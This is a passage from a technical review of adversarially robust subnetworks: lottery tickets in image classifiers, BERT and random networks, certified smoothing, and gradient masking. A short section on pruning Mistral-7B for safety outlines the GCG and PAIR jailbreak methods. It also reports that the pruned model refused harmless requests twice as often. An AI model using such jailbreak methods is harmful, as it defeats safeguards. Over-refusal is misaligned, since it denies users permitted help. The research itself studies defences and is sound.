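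Sehwag and colleagues report only the accuracy that each search aimed for, so we don't know the clean accuracy of the subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy. It must be at least 43.5%, since an attacker can leave an image unchanged, and it is probably well below 95%. The two adversarially trained dense networks with 44.2% and 51.9% robust accuracy had clean accuracies of 79.4% and 82.7%. At 80% clean accuracy, the subnetwork would be a useful robust classifier, but at 55%, its robustness would come with a large loss of clean accuracy.

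Sehwag and colleagues also don't report the variation between runs, and they report no AutoAttack results for any of the nine subnetworks. In this experiment they tried only 50% sparsity, which allows more possible masks per layer than any other sparsity. The search might find much less robustness in a clean-trained network at 90% or 99%. Fu and colleagues later found robust subnetworks, which they call natural robust trained tickets, in other clean-trained networks and compared them with subnetworks of random networks.

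### What the certified figure guarantees

The 53.0% in the same row rests on a different kind of evidence. Randomized smoothing turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that decides by vote. To classify an image, a program makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel value of each copy, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

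Suppose that the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then no change to the image can alter the answer of $g$ if the length of the change (its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is less than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still overlaps heavily with the original one. A label that won by a large margin can't lose its majority in the part that differs.

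Sehwag and colleagues used clearly visible noise, with σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 of 255 steps. They required a radius $R$ of 110/255. By the formula, the winning label then needs a probability of at least 95.8%. They estimated this probability from 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error per image, so about 9,640 of the copies have to receive the same label. An image counts towards the 53.0% if it passes this test and the label is correct.

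The radius of 110/255 substitutes for the limit of 2/255 per pixel value. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255, the length of the change is $\sqrt{3072} \times 2/255$, or about 110.9/255. The certificate therefore covers all the allowed perturbations except the largest.

This calculation doesn't use an attack. The certificate covers every change within the radius, so a stronger attack can't lower the 53.0%. That figure is therefore a lower bound, apart from a small chance of sampling error, while the 43.5%, like any PGD result, is an upper bound.

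The guarantee applies to the vote $g$, not to the subnetwork $f$ itself. A perturbation within the radius may well fool $f$ when it classifies the perturbed image once, without added noise. Getting the guarantee requires running $f$ on thousands of noisy copies of each image. The certified subnetwork's 53.0% also does not mean that it is better than the subnetwork with 43.5%, because the 53.0% is for a perturbation limit only a quarter as large.

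The search for this subnetwork used no adversarial examples. Its loss, stability training, penalizes differences between the network's outputs on an image and on a noisy copy of it. Sehwag and colleagues don't report how the dense clean-trained network does in the same vote, so we can't tell how much of the 53.0% is due to the mask. Ordinary networks usually do poorly on images this noisy, which suggests the mask contributed a good deal.

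The highest certified accuracy, 63.6%, came from a subnetwork of the adversarially trained network, compared with 61.1% for the dense network that Sehwag and colleagues had trained for smoothing. A search with a newer smoothing method raised the subnetwork result to 64.3%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a subnetwork of an adversarially trained network also outperformed the dense smoothing network, 61.3% to 60.1%. Sehwag and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. One possible reason is that the subnetwork was optimized twice, first by adversarial training and then by the search.

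### The reverse result

Robust training lowers clean accuracy, but removing weights can recover most of the loss. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 82.7%, compared with 95.0% for the clean-trained one. Sehwag and colleagues searched the adversarially trained network for a subnetwork with high clean accuracy, and found one that reached 94.1% with half of the weights deleted. For the smoothing network, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 93.7%. They don't report the robust accuracy of these subnetworks, but it is probably far lower than that of the dense networks they came from.

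This makes the 43.5% harder to interpret. If that subnetwork shows that clean training leaves a robust classifier inside the network, then the one with 94.1% shows that adversarial training leaves a highly accurate and probably fragile one, even though the training penalized fragility at every step. Both may be true. Searching over so many masks may also be able to move a network a long way towards almost any goal.

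The original training still mattered. When the search was for robust accuracy, the adversarially trained network did 7.9 points better than the clean-trained one. When the search was for clean accuracy, the clean-trained network did only 0.9 points better. At this sparsity, it was therefore easier to get clean accuracy from a robust network than to get robustness from a clean-trained one.

### Robust tickets in BERT

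The best-known work on language models uses BERT, a model with about 110 million weights that was pre-trained to predict missing words in ordinary text. Users normally fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of their own task. Neither stage involves adversarial examples, so BERT counts as clean-trained.

Attacks on text work differently from attacks on images because a word can't be changed by 8/255 the way a pixel value can. TextFooler finds the words that matter most for the prediction and replaces them with synonyms until the predicted label changes. BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest the replacements, and TextBugger also misspells words. These attacks are too slow to use in a mask search, so the search instead makes small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

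Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, began much like Sehwag and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT on a task, froze its weights and spent 20 epochs using an adversarial loss to search for a mask. But then they reset the kept weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned the subnetwork for three epochs on unmodified text, so all of their results describe the retrained subnetwork.

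On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the subnetwork had 20% of the weights removed. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 55.6%, compared with 12.2% for the full BERT after ordinary fine-tuning. The subnetwork also did better under two other attacks, with 55.2% against 7.8% under BERT-Attack and 57.6% against 25.8% under TextBugger. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.8% for the subnetwork and 94.1% for the full model. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that adjusts all the weights, reached only 27.2% under TextFooler.

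The retraining used no adversarial examples, so the robustness must come from the mask. Comparisons with other masks support this. Under TextFooler, a random mask with the same sparsity gave 7.4%, and a mask from the same search without the adversarial loss gave 5.4%. Ordinary training with the mask evidently produces a more robust network. This differs from HYDRA's finding. Zheng and colleagues give no results for the subnetwork before retraining, so their experiment doesn't show that the original network already contained a robust classifier. It supports the robust version of Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis, in which the subnetwork still has to be trained.

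The pre-trained values are also essential. When Zheng and colleagues gave the kept weights new random values before fine-tuning, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 0.2% on IMDB. They also tried keeping the full network and giving new random values only to the weights that the mask would have removed. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, this network's accuracy under attack was 18.6% on IMDB, far below the subnetwork's 55.6%. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, it was 27.5%, slightly above the subnetwork's 26.7%. On that task, erasing what these weights had learned seems to help about as much as removing them, at least with longer training.

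*Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* reports that a good mask emerges very early in training. Its method removes whole units and attention heads (the parts of BERT that relate words to one another) instead of single weights. The search gives each unit and head a coefficient, and trains the coefficients and the weights together on adversarial examples. It stops once the mask has almost stopped changing, typically after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. The method then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the units, resets the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tunes them on clean text for ten epochs. The whole procedure was 7 to 14 times as fast as adversarial training with PGD.

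This is even further from HYDRA's design, because the weights change during the search as well as after it. But the final subnetwork doesn't inherit the adversarially trained weights, so only the choice of heads and units can transfer the robustness to it.

The early-bird paper also repeated Zheng and colleagues' method, so the two sets of results can be checked against each other. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. The figures for three epochs of fine-tuning come from Zheng and colleagues, and the rest come from the early-bird paper. AG News is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

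| Network | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, 3 epochs | 12.2% | 5.0% | 14.9% |
| Robust ticket, 3 epochs | 55.6% | 26.7% | 28.5% |
| Full BERT, 10 epochs | 11.8% | 17.9% | 28.6% |
| Robust ticket, repeated | 58.6% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Early-bird ticket, 10 epochs | 63.8% | 28.8% | 41.0% |

The full BERT was much more robust on SST-2 and AG News in the later paper, probably because it was fine-tuned for longer, although other details may differ. This roughly halved the advantage of Zheng and colleagues' subnetwork, from 21.7 to 10.7 points on SST-2 and from 13.6 to 6.6 points on AG News. On IMDB the advantage grew slightly, from 43.4 to 46.8 points. The advantage seems reliably large for long film reviews and more modest elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues also tried sparsities from 10% to 90% and reported the most robust subnetwork for each task, which favours their method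 a little.

### Masks without retraining in language models

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) provide a closer parallel to HYDRA in *A Win-win Deal*. They searched for masks in BERT and, in some experiments, never changed a weight afterwards. They studied robustness to dataset bias, a cue in the training data that predicts the label for the wrong reason. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Training pairs that share many words usually have the answer "yes", so a model can score well by counting shared words. It then fails on pairs such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". The HANS test set consists of pairs for which this shortcut doesn't work.

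Liu and colleagues took a BERT that had learned the shortcut through ordinary fine-tuning and searched it for subnetworks, using a loss that discourages the shortcut. The loss combines BERT's prediction with that of a simple classifier given only the shortcut cue, so a subnetwork gains little by relying on that cue. At sparsities from 20% to 70%, the resulting subnetworks did better than the full model on test sets without the shortcut and kept at least 95% of its performance on ordinary test data. They did about as well as subnetworks from a BERT that had been fine-tuned against the shortcut from the start. At 90% sparsity, performance dropped sharply.

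The search even worked in pre-trained BERT before any fine-tuning. Below 50% sparsity, the subnetworks it found were comparable to a full BERT fine-tuned with the debiasing loss. Pre-training had already given the weights much of their structure, so this differs from finding a subnetwork in a randomly initialized network.

Liu and colleagues then added HANS-type training examples to the search to see how far a mask could go. Subnetworks of the ordinary fine-tuned BERT now scored almost 100% on HANS, with no weight changed. But when the team reset the kept weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned them with the ordinary loss, accuracy on HANS fell to just under 90% at 50% sparsity, because retraining on biased data brought some of the bias back. These experiments show that masks alone can remove reliance on a known shortcut. The experiments don't involve an attacker who looks for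 the worst change to each input, which is a harder problem.

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to chat models in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. They removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's seven billion weights to make it refuse harmful requests more reliably. They scored each weight by its size and the strength of the signals passing through it, once while the model wrote unsafe responses and once while it wrote safe ones. They then deleted weights with a high ratio of unsafe to safe scores, a few at a time, without retraining the model.

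The share of unsafe responses to a standard set of harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. Si and colleagues also tested the model against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The success rate of GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of text that triggers compliance, fell from 53.2% to 17.5%. The success rate of PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, fell from 54.0% to 21.8%.

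The search used no jailbreaks to choose weights, so this is some evidence that deletion can improve resistance to attacks that the search never used. However, the pruned model refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Some of the added resistance may come from the model refusing more often.

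## What has been found inside networks that were never trained?

A network with random weights labels about one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly, which is no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues ran their adversarial mask search in such networks and found subnetworks nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks. They call these subnetworks robust scratch tickets (RSTs).

### RSTs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

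The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet-18 and WideResNet-32, which is deeper and has about four times as many weights. For each architecture, Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a dense network as a baseline and searched for masks in a network that still had its random weights. Robust accuracy was measured against PGD-20 attacks at ε = 8/255, and the RST results are averages of three runs.

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
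|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 11.2 million | 81.73% | 50.19% |
| RST with 20% of a random ResNet-18 | 2.2 million | 79.30% | 48.11% |
| Dense WideResNet-32, adversarially trained | about 45 million | 85.93% | 52.27% |
| RST with 10% of a random WideResNet-32 | about 4.5 million | 83.45% | 51.33% |

The ResNet-18 RST is 2.43 points below the dense ResNet-18 in clean accuracy and 2.08 points below in robust accuracy. The WideResNet-32 RST is more accurate than the dense ResNet-18 on both measures with 60% fewer weights, although a dense WideResNet-32 is better. Fu and colleagues also cite a winning ticket of the older kind, which Li and colleagues found in WideResNet-32 and trained adversarially. It kept 20% of the weights and had a robust accuracy of 50.48%, about a point less than the WideResNet-32 RST with 10%.

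Most of the other results appear only as curves. Fu and colleagues describe RSTs as comparable to the dense network when 5% to 40% of the weights remain. Above 60%, the subnetwork is too close to the random network it came from, and at the lowest percentages it has too few weights.

The description seems to overstate clean accuracy at remaining ratios near 5%. Fu and colleagues also tested a defence that picks one RST at random from a pool for each prediction, so its clean accuracy should equal the pool's average. With six ResNet-18 RSTs at remaining ratios from 5% to 30%, the defence's clean accuracy was 77.49%, 4.2 points below the dense network. Without the 5% RST it was 78.06%, which implies roughly 75% for that RST alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the average for six RSTs was 4.8 points below the dense network with ResNet-18 and 6.4 points below it with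 WideResNet-32.

All of these robust accuracies were measured against PGD-20 attacks, and they are lower under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a benchmark of methods for making pruned networks robust, attempted to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results and reported accuracies about 15 points lower.

On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared RSTs from two larger random networks with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that has about as many weights.

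| Network | Remaining ratio | Weights | Clean / robust, ε = 2/255 | Clean / robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 100% | 11.17 million | 56.25% / 37.09% | 50.41% / 25.46% |
| RST in random ResNet-50 | 40% | 9.41 million | 53.84% / 35.24% | 46.36% / 21.99% |
| RST in random ResNet-101 | 25% | 10.62 million | 60.56% / 40.65% | 54.84% / 26.68% |

The ResNet-101 RST does better on every measure, and the ResNet-50 RST does worse on all of them. But ResNet-101 has more than five times as many layers as ResNet-18, and deeper networks usually do better on ImageNet however their weights are obtained. The table has no adversarially trained ResNet-101, dense or pruned, so we can't use it to measure how much robustness is lost by choosing a mask instead of training the weights. It does show that RSTs aren't limited to small images in ten classes.

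Outside image classification, *You Can Have Better Graph Neural Networks by Not Training Weights* (2022) searched for subnetworks in untrained graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. Sparser subnetworks were more robust to changes in the links and in the items' features, and at 90% sparsity they could be more robust than trained dense networks.

### Which random networks work best

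Larger random networks contain better RSTs. In *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran the same search on four designs, at ten remaining ratios from 7% to 70%. Average robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.3% for ResNet-18, 47.6% for ResNet-34, 49.1% for WideResNet-32 and 49.7% for WideResNet-38. Average clean accuracy rose in the same order, from 77.9% to 81.9%.

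The number of weights kept mattered less than the size of the starting network. Across all ten ratios, the ResNet-18 subnetworks stayed between 45.1% and 47.3%, and the WideResNet-32 subnetworks stayed between 48.5% and 49.6%. A WideResNet-32 subnetwork with about 3 million weights was more robust than a ResNet-18 subnetwork with nearly 8 million. Some of this advantage comes from the better design, since adversarially trained dense networks also improve with size. But in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the dense WideResNet-32 was only 1.1 points ahead of the dense ResNet-18, compared with 2.8 points for the subnetworks. Ramanujan and colleagues had likewise found that, on unmodified images, untrained subnetworks came closer to the accuracy of trained networks as the random network grew wider and deeper.

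The distribution of the random weights also affects accuracy. Fu and colleagues found RSTs with all four standard initializations they tried. The signed constant initialization, which gives every weight in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign, had the highest clean and robust accuracy at every remaining ratio they compared. They don't explain the advantage. One possible reason is that the other three methods draw many weights close to zero. Keeping or removing such a weight hardly changes the output, so the mask has less control over what the network computes.

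Searching with seven-step PGD, a stronger attack, gave more robust masks than searching with one-step attacks. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that random networks contain better RSTs than the ones they found.

The pattern of removal made the largest difference. A convolutional layer, the main kind of layer in these networks, turns one stack of channels (image-like grids of numbers) into another. A kernel, which is a small grid of weights, usually three by three, connects each input channel to each output channel. Fu and colleagues normally let the search remove weights individually, but they also tried masks that keep or remove whole rows of a kernel, whole kernels or whole channels. Row-wise and kernel-wise masks still produced RSTs, but with a larger loss of robustness relative to the adversarially trained dense network. With channel-wise masks, they found no subnetwork with decent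 robustness.

Their explanation is that a whole block of random weights is unlikely to extract a meaningful and robust feature by chance. This is plausible because a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights in 196,608 rows and 65,536 kernels, but only 256 output channels to choose among. Any channel that is kept also keeps all of its random weights, useful or not. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) proved that a similar gap exists in a much simpler case, where a random network is pruned to imitate a single unit. The network's width must grow in proportion to the desired precision if only whole units can be removed, but only with the logarithm of the precision if single weights can be removed. Their theorem doesn't cover deep networks or attacks.

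### Random, clean-trained and adversarially trained networks

The same search works in trained networks, where Fu and colleagues call the subnetworks it finds robust trained tickets, or RTTs. An adversarial RTT comes from an adversarially trained network, and a natural RTT comes from a clean-trained one. Sehwag and colleagues had already found subnetworks of both kinds, but they had no random network for comparison.

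At equal remaining ratios, adversarial RTTs were the most robust, followed by RSTs and then natural RTTs, for both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12/255 and 16/255, the gap between RSTs and natural RTTs grew. Natural RTTs still had decent robustness, even though the dense networks they came from had almost none.

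The ranking is less certain for clean accuracy. The main paper also puts RSTs ahead of natural RTTs on this measure, but Fu, Yu and colleagues describe the two as comparable in *Supplementary Materials of Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*. Adversarial RTTs generally had the highest clean accuracy. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they averaged 77.33% across remaining ratios of 3%, 5%, 7% and 10%, compared with 75.34% for RSTs.

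The second place of RSTs casts some doubt on the idea that the search uncovers robust features left by clean training. A clean-trained network has learned a great deal about the images, and some of that ought to help a search for a robust classifier, but searching a random network, which has learned nothing, worked better.

To explain this, Fu and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of ResNet-18 reacts to noise. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer with and without it. The noise changed the outputs a lot in the clean-trained network and much less in the adversarially trained one. They conclude that subnetworks of a clean-trained network are potentially less robust because the full network is more sensitive to changes in its input.

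This is a reasonable guess, but the measurement supports it only indirectly. It was made on dense networks, and a mask that removes 80% or 90% of the weights can change their sensitivity completely. It also used random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the most harmful direction, so a network can cope well with the noise and still fail under PGD. Low sensitivity is also not enough for robust accuracy, because a network that gave the same output for every image would have zero sensitivity but poor accuracy. Testing whether less sensitive clean-trained networks contain better subnetworks would give more direct evidence, but Fu and colleagues didn't do this.

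Weight magnitudes could also account for some of the difference. The RSTs in this comparison came from networks with signed constant weights, which had already given better results than the other random weights. Training makes the magnitudes unequal, so a natural RTT may do worse because some of its weights are too small to be useful, whatever features the network has learned. Comparing natural RTTs with RSTs whose weights vary similarly in magnitude would help separate the two explanations, but Fu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

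In another experiment, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gave its last layer new random weights, and searched the network for subnetworks that classify CIFAR-100. These subnetworks were less robust than RSTs from a random ResNet-18, by 1.68 points at a remaining ratio of 5%. They were also less robust than subnetworks of a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 itself. When the new task was SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, RSTs were up to 2.75 points more robust than the transferred subnetworks. RSTs also did better when the network was trained on SVHN and then searched for subnetworks that classify CIFAR-10.

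So even robust training didn't help when it was for a different task. Random weights may be a more neutral starting point for the search, since training makes a network's units depend on one another in ways that suit the original task. Fu and colleagues point out that this has a practical use, since one random network can serve several tasks with only a new mask for each.

### Training the weights that the mask keeps

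If an RST is a good classifier only compared with other untrained networks, adversarially training its weights should improve it a lot. Fu and colleagues tried this by keeping the mask and training the remaining weights, starting either from their existing random values or from newly drawn ones.

At remaining ratios from 1% to 20%, training from the existing values usually gave the most robust version of the subnetwork. The gain over the untrained RST was modest, ranging from -0.22 to 3.52 points. It was larger at very high remaining ratios, because the untrained RST is still close to a random network at those ratios.

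Training from new values was less successful. At remaining ratios between 5% and 20%, it only matched the robustness of the untrained RST or did slightly worse. At 1% in very large networks such as WideResNet-32, however, it gave more robustness than the untrained RST. Clean accuracy followed much the same pattern, although in WideResNet-32 it was slightly higher after training from new values than in the untrained RST.

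Fu and colleagues see this as another lottery ticket phenomenon, since the mask works better with the original random values than with fresh ones. The result is less surprising than it was for Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets, because here the search chose the mask to suit those particular values. If a random weight changes sign, it may no longer be worth keeping.

Adversarially training the weights after the search improves robustness only slightly. Fu and colleagues suggest that choosing the locations of weights may be about as effective as adversarially training their values. They drew on earlier work by Qiu and Suda, which argued that the locations of weights hold most of the information that training produces. On this view, the search gives an RST the robustness that training would otherwise provide.

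The search doesn't completely replace adversarial training. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial RTTs were also more robust than RSTs trained from their existing values. The RTTs came from a network that was adversarially trained with all its weights before the mask search, while the RSTs were found first and then adversarially trained with only the kept weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training needs the extra weights, even if most of them can be removed afterwards.

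### Networks whose weights are all +1 or −1

In *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used an extreme form of signed constant initialization, setting every weight in the network to +1 or −1 at random. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied BERT.) They then searched for a mask using adversarial examples from a ten-step PGD attack. Their main network was a ResNet-34 with 21.3 million weights, and they tested the pruned networks with AutoAttack.

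Networks with weights of ±1 can make the same predictions as networks with signed constant weights of any other size. These networks apply batch normalization after each convolutional layer. It rescales the layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance, which cancels the effect of multiplying all the layer's weights by, say, ten. The final layer isn't normalized, but multiplying all its outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted label stays the same.

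The scale of the final outputs does affect the search. With 512 units feeding a dense final layer, switching to ±1 makes the outputs 16 times as large, so the loss is computed as if nearly every prediction were completely certain. Liu and colleagues show that the gradient nearly vanishes for images the network gets right and becomes very large for those it gets wrong. They add another batch normalization step after the final layer, which cancels the factor of 16. This may also help the attack used in the search, since very large outputs cause the same problem for PGD.

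Liu and colleagues tried four ranges of random starting scores at 99% sparsity. The extra step raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from between 31.04% and 41.01% to between 44.41% and 45.06%. It also raised robust accuracy for signed constant weights from 39.62% to 45.01%, which is within the same range, so using ±1 weights made little difference.

The other change concerned how many weights to keep in each layer. If layer $i$ has $n_i$ weights and keeps $m_i$ of them, their rule is

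$$m_i = c\, n_i^{\,p} \quad \text{for every layer } i,$$

where $p$ is between 0 and 1 and the constant $c$ makes the kept weights add up to a total fixed in advance. With $p = 1$, every layer keeps the same share, as in Fu and colleagues' search. With $p = 0$, every layer keeps the same number, and a layer that has too few weights stays whole. Liu and colleagues proved that equal shares approximately maximize the number of possible masks. Equal numbers maximize an upper bound on the number of paths from the input to the output.

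At 99% sparsity, keeping an equal share of each layer's weights would leave the first layer of the ResNet-34 with 17 of its 1,728 weights. That layer has 64 filters (sets of weights that each produce one output channel), so at least 47 of them would have no weights. With $p = 0.1$, the rule keeps all of the first layer's weights and about 0.3% of the weights in each of the largest layers. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for three values of $p$.

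| Exponent $p$ | 50% removed | 80% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed | 99.8% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.35% | 15.03% | 42.65% | 44.88% | 33.09% |
| 0.5 | 9.21% | 32.70% | 43.62% | 42.45% | 30.08% |
| 1 | 42.85% | 43.23% | 41.12% | 34.57% | 20.56% |

At 99% sparsity, $p = 0.1$ is ten points better than equal shares. At 50% it performs very badly, because the rule leaves more than half of the layers unpruned, and an unpruned layer of random weights mostly adds noise. The choice of budgets can therefore determine whether a search finds a robust subnetwork.

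Other results also show that equal shares work poorly at high sparsity. On random networks and unmodified images, Christopherson and colleagues found that edge-popup's accuracy with equal shares fell from 77.7% at 90% sparsity to 60.6% at 95%. *Adversarial Pruning* found that only two methods exceeded 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, both of which optimize the share for each layer.

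Liu and colleagues also remark that robust accuracy peaks at a much higher sparsity than clean accuracy, which Ramanujan and colleagues found to be highest at 50%. The evidence for this is weak for equal shares, because the peak at 80% is only 0.4 points above the result at 50%, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

With the best settings, the subnetwork kept 1% of the weights and had 45.06% robust accuracy and 76.59% clean accuracy. The table compares it with other versions of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, all tested with AutoAttack.

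| Network | Weights kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarially trained | 100% | 80.99% | 43.26% |
| Dense with binary weights, adversarially trained | 100% | 74.37% | 40.34% |
| HYDRA with $p = 0.1$, retrained after pruning | 1% | 75.31% | 42.73% |
| RST from Fu and colleagues' search | 1% | 65.93% | 34.95% |
| Subnetwork with ±1 weights | 1% | 76.59% | 45.06% |

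About 213,000 untrained weights had higher robust accuracy than 21.3 million adversarially trained ones, though not higher clean accuracy. The result depends somewhat on which trained network is used for comparison. TRADES, another common form of adversarial training, gave the dense network 49.07%. Dense networks with about 200,000 weights, adversarially trained from scratch, reached 42.01% or 38.81% depending on their shape. Liu and colleagues also compared settings by their test results, which slightly favours the winning figure. The low figure for the RST search is for networks with 1% of their weights remaining, below the range in which Fu and colleagues considered RSTs comparable to dense networks.

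On harder datasets, the subnetwork compared less well with a full-precision dense network trained adversarially. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 4/255, the subnetwork reached 34.83% and the dense network 36.63%. On a hundred classes of ImageNet at ε = 2/255, the subnetwork reached 33.04% and the dense network 53.92%. A dense network with binary weights reached only 34.20% on the ImageNet classes, so restricting the weights to two values seems to account for much of the gap. A larger network didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the subnetwork of a ResNet-50 reached 42.72%, less than that of the ResNet-34, perhaps because Liu and colleagues had chosen $p$ for the smaller network.

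They also tried a search that needs less computation because it takes one attack step per update and reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. Robust accuracy fell from 45.06% to 40.77% in the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and from 39.65% to 30.86% in a ResNet-18, but only from 34.83% to 34.45% on CIFAR-100.

Finally, Liu and colleagues examined which weights the masks kept in a few convolutional layers with 256 input and 256 output channels at 99% sparsity. About 40% of the channels had lost all their weights, whereas a random mask would leave about 23 weights per channel and would almost never empty one. The kept weights also clustered within kernels. Many kernels kept more than three of their nine weights, which is very rare in a random mask, and a few kept all nine. In two consecutive layers, the emptied output channels of the first matched the emptied input channels of the second, so the mask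 had removed whole units.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that removing whole channels may yield robust subnetworks, although this approach failed for Fu and colleagues. The two findings are compatible. If a layer loses 40% of its channels and keeps 1% of its weights, the surviving channels still keep less than 2% of theirs, so most of the selection happens inside the channels. Liu and colleagues saw the same clustering when they searched with unmodified images, so it isn't a sign of robustness. It may come partly from the search method, since the scores around a unit stop changing once the mask has cut that unit off.

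## Does the reported robustness survive stronger attacks and independent tests?

Most of the main robustness figures for these subnetworks come from PGD, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. If the gradient points in a useless direction, PGD fails and the image counts as correctly classified, even though an adversarial example may lie close by. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular concern for an adversarial mask search because the search only lowers the loss on the examples that PGD finds, and a mask can do that either by making the network robust or by making PGD fail.

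### How misleading gradients make a network look robust

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built an extreme case in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They froze the weights of ordinary, non-robust image classifiers and added a small network in front to process each image first. They trained this front end on PGD examples for at most one epoch with a tiny learning rate. The trained front end left images almost unchanged, so a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept its clean accuracy of 91%.

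Under PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, the combined network was 88% accurate, compared with 0% for the classifier alone. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered this only to 75%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 1%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker computed gradients as if the front end were absent and then ran the perturbed images through the whole network. The front end had therefore made the combined network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust.

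A function of one number shows how this can happen. The function $x + 0.001\sin(50{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, so putting it in front of a classifier changes almost nothing. Its slope, however, swings between −49 and 51, and is negative at about 49% of points, whereas the slope of $x$ is always 1. An attacker who follows the sign of the slope moves in the wrong direction nearly half the time. (Boytsov and colleagues didn't establish that their front end works in exactly this way.)

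The front end's training resembles an adversarial mask search in that both keep the classifier's weights fixed and adjust something else to lower the loss on PGD examples. A good result against PGD is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even with many steps and restarts, although the resemblance doesn't show that robust subnetworks mask gradients.

Boytsov and colleagues describe several signs of masking. One is that accuracy falls too slowly as the perturbation limit grows. No classifier should do better than chance if the attacker may change every pixel value by its full range, but the accuracy of their masked networks never reached zero. Another sign is that gradient-free attacks are more effective than gradient-based ones. Their ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training showed the opposite, with 42% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53% under a version that estimates the gradient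 by changing the input slightly and measuring the loss.

AutoAttack detects many cases of gradient masking because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, but it can miss some. When the frozen classifier had been adversarially trained at ε = 2/255, the network with the front end kept 41.0% accuracy under the full AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial examples made for the classifier alone lowered the combined network's accuracy to 15.2%. An AutoAttack figure is much better evidence than a PGD figure, but it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

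### Robust scratch tickets under AutoAttack

Fu and colleagues found their RSTs with seven-step PGD and then tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two perturbation limits. The dense networks in the top row are adversarially trained.

| Weights kept | ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | ResNet-18, ε = 12/255 | WideResNet-32, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-32, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
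| 100% (dense) | 46.39% | 41.13% | 49.66% | 44.97% |
| 5% | 45.75% | 41.43% | 48.90% | 44.76% |
| 10% | 45.30% | 40.84% | 43.91% | 43.67% |
| 20% | 42.55% | 37.97% | 46.80% | 43.75% |
| 30% | 45.14% | 39.94% | 48.91% | 44.53% |
| 50% | 42.19% | 37.75% | 48.28% | 42.35% |
| 70% | 42.18% | 37.80% | 44.46% | 39.04% |

Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the RST with 5% of ResNet-18's weights is 0.64 points behind the dense network. Most of the other RSTs with 5% to 30% of the weights are within four points of their dense network, so the main claim holds under this attack. The evidence is weaker for the ResNet-18 RST with 20% of the weights, whose gap grows from about two points under PGD-20 to 3.84 under AutoAttack.

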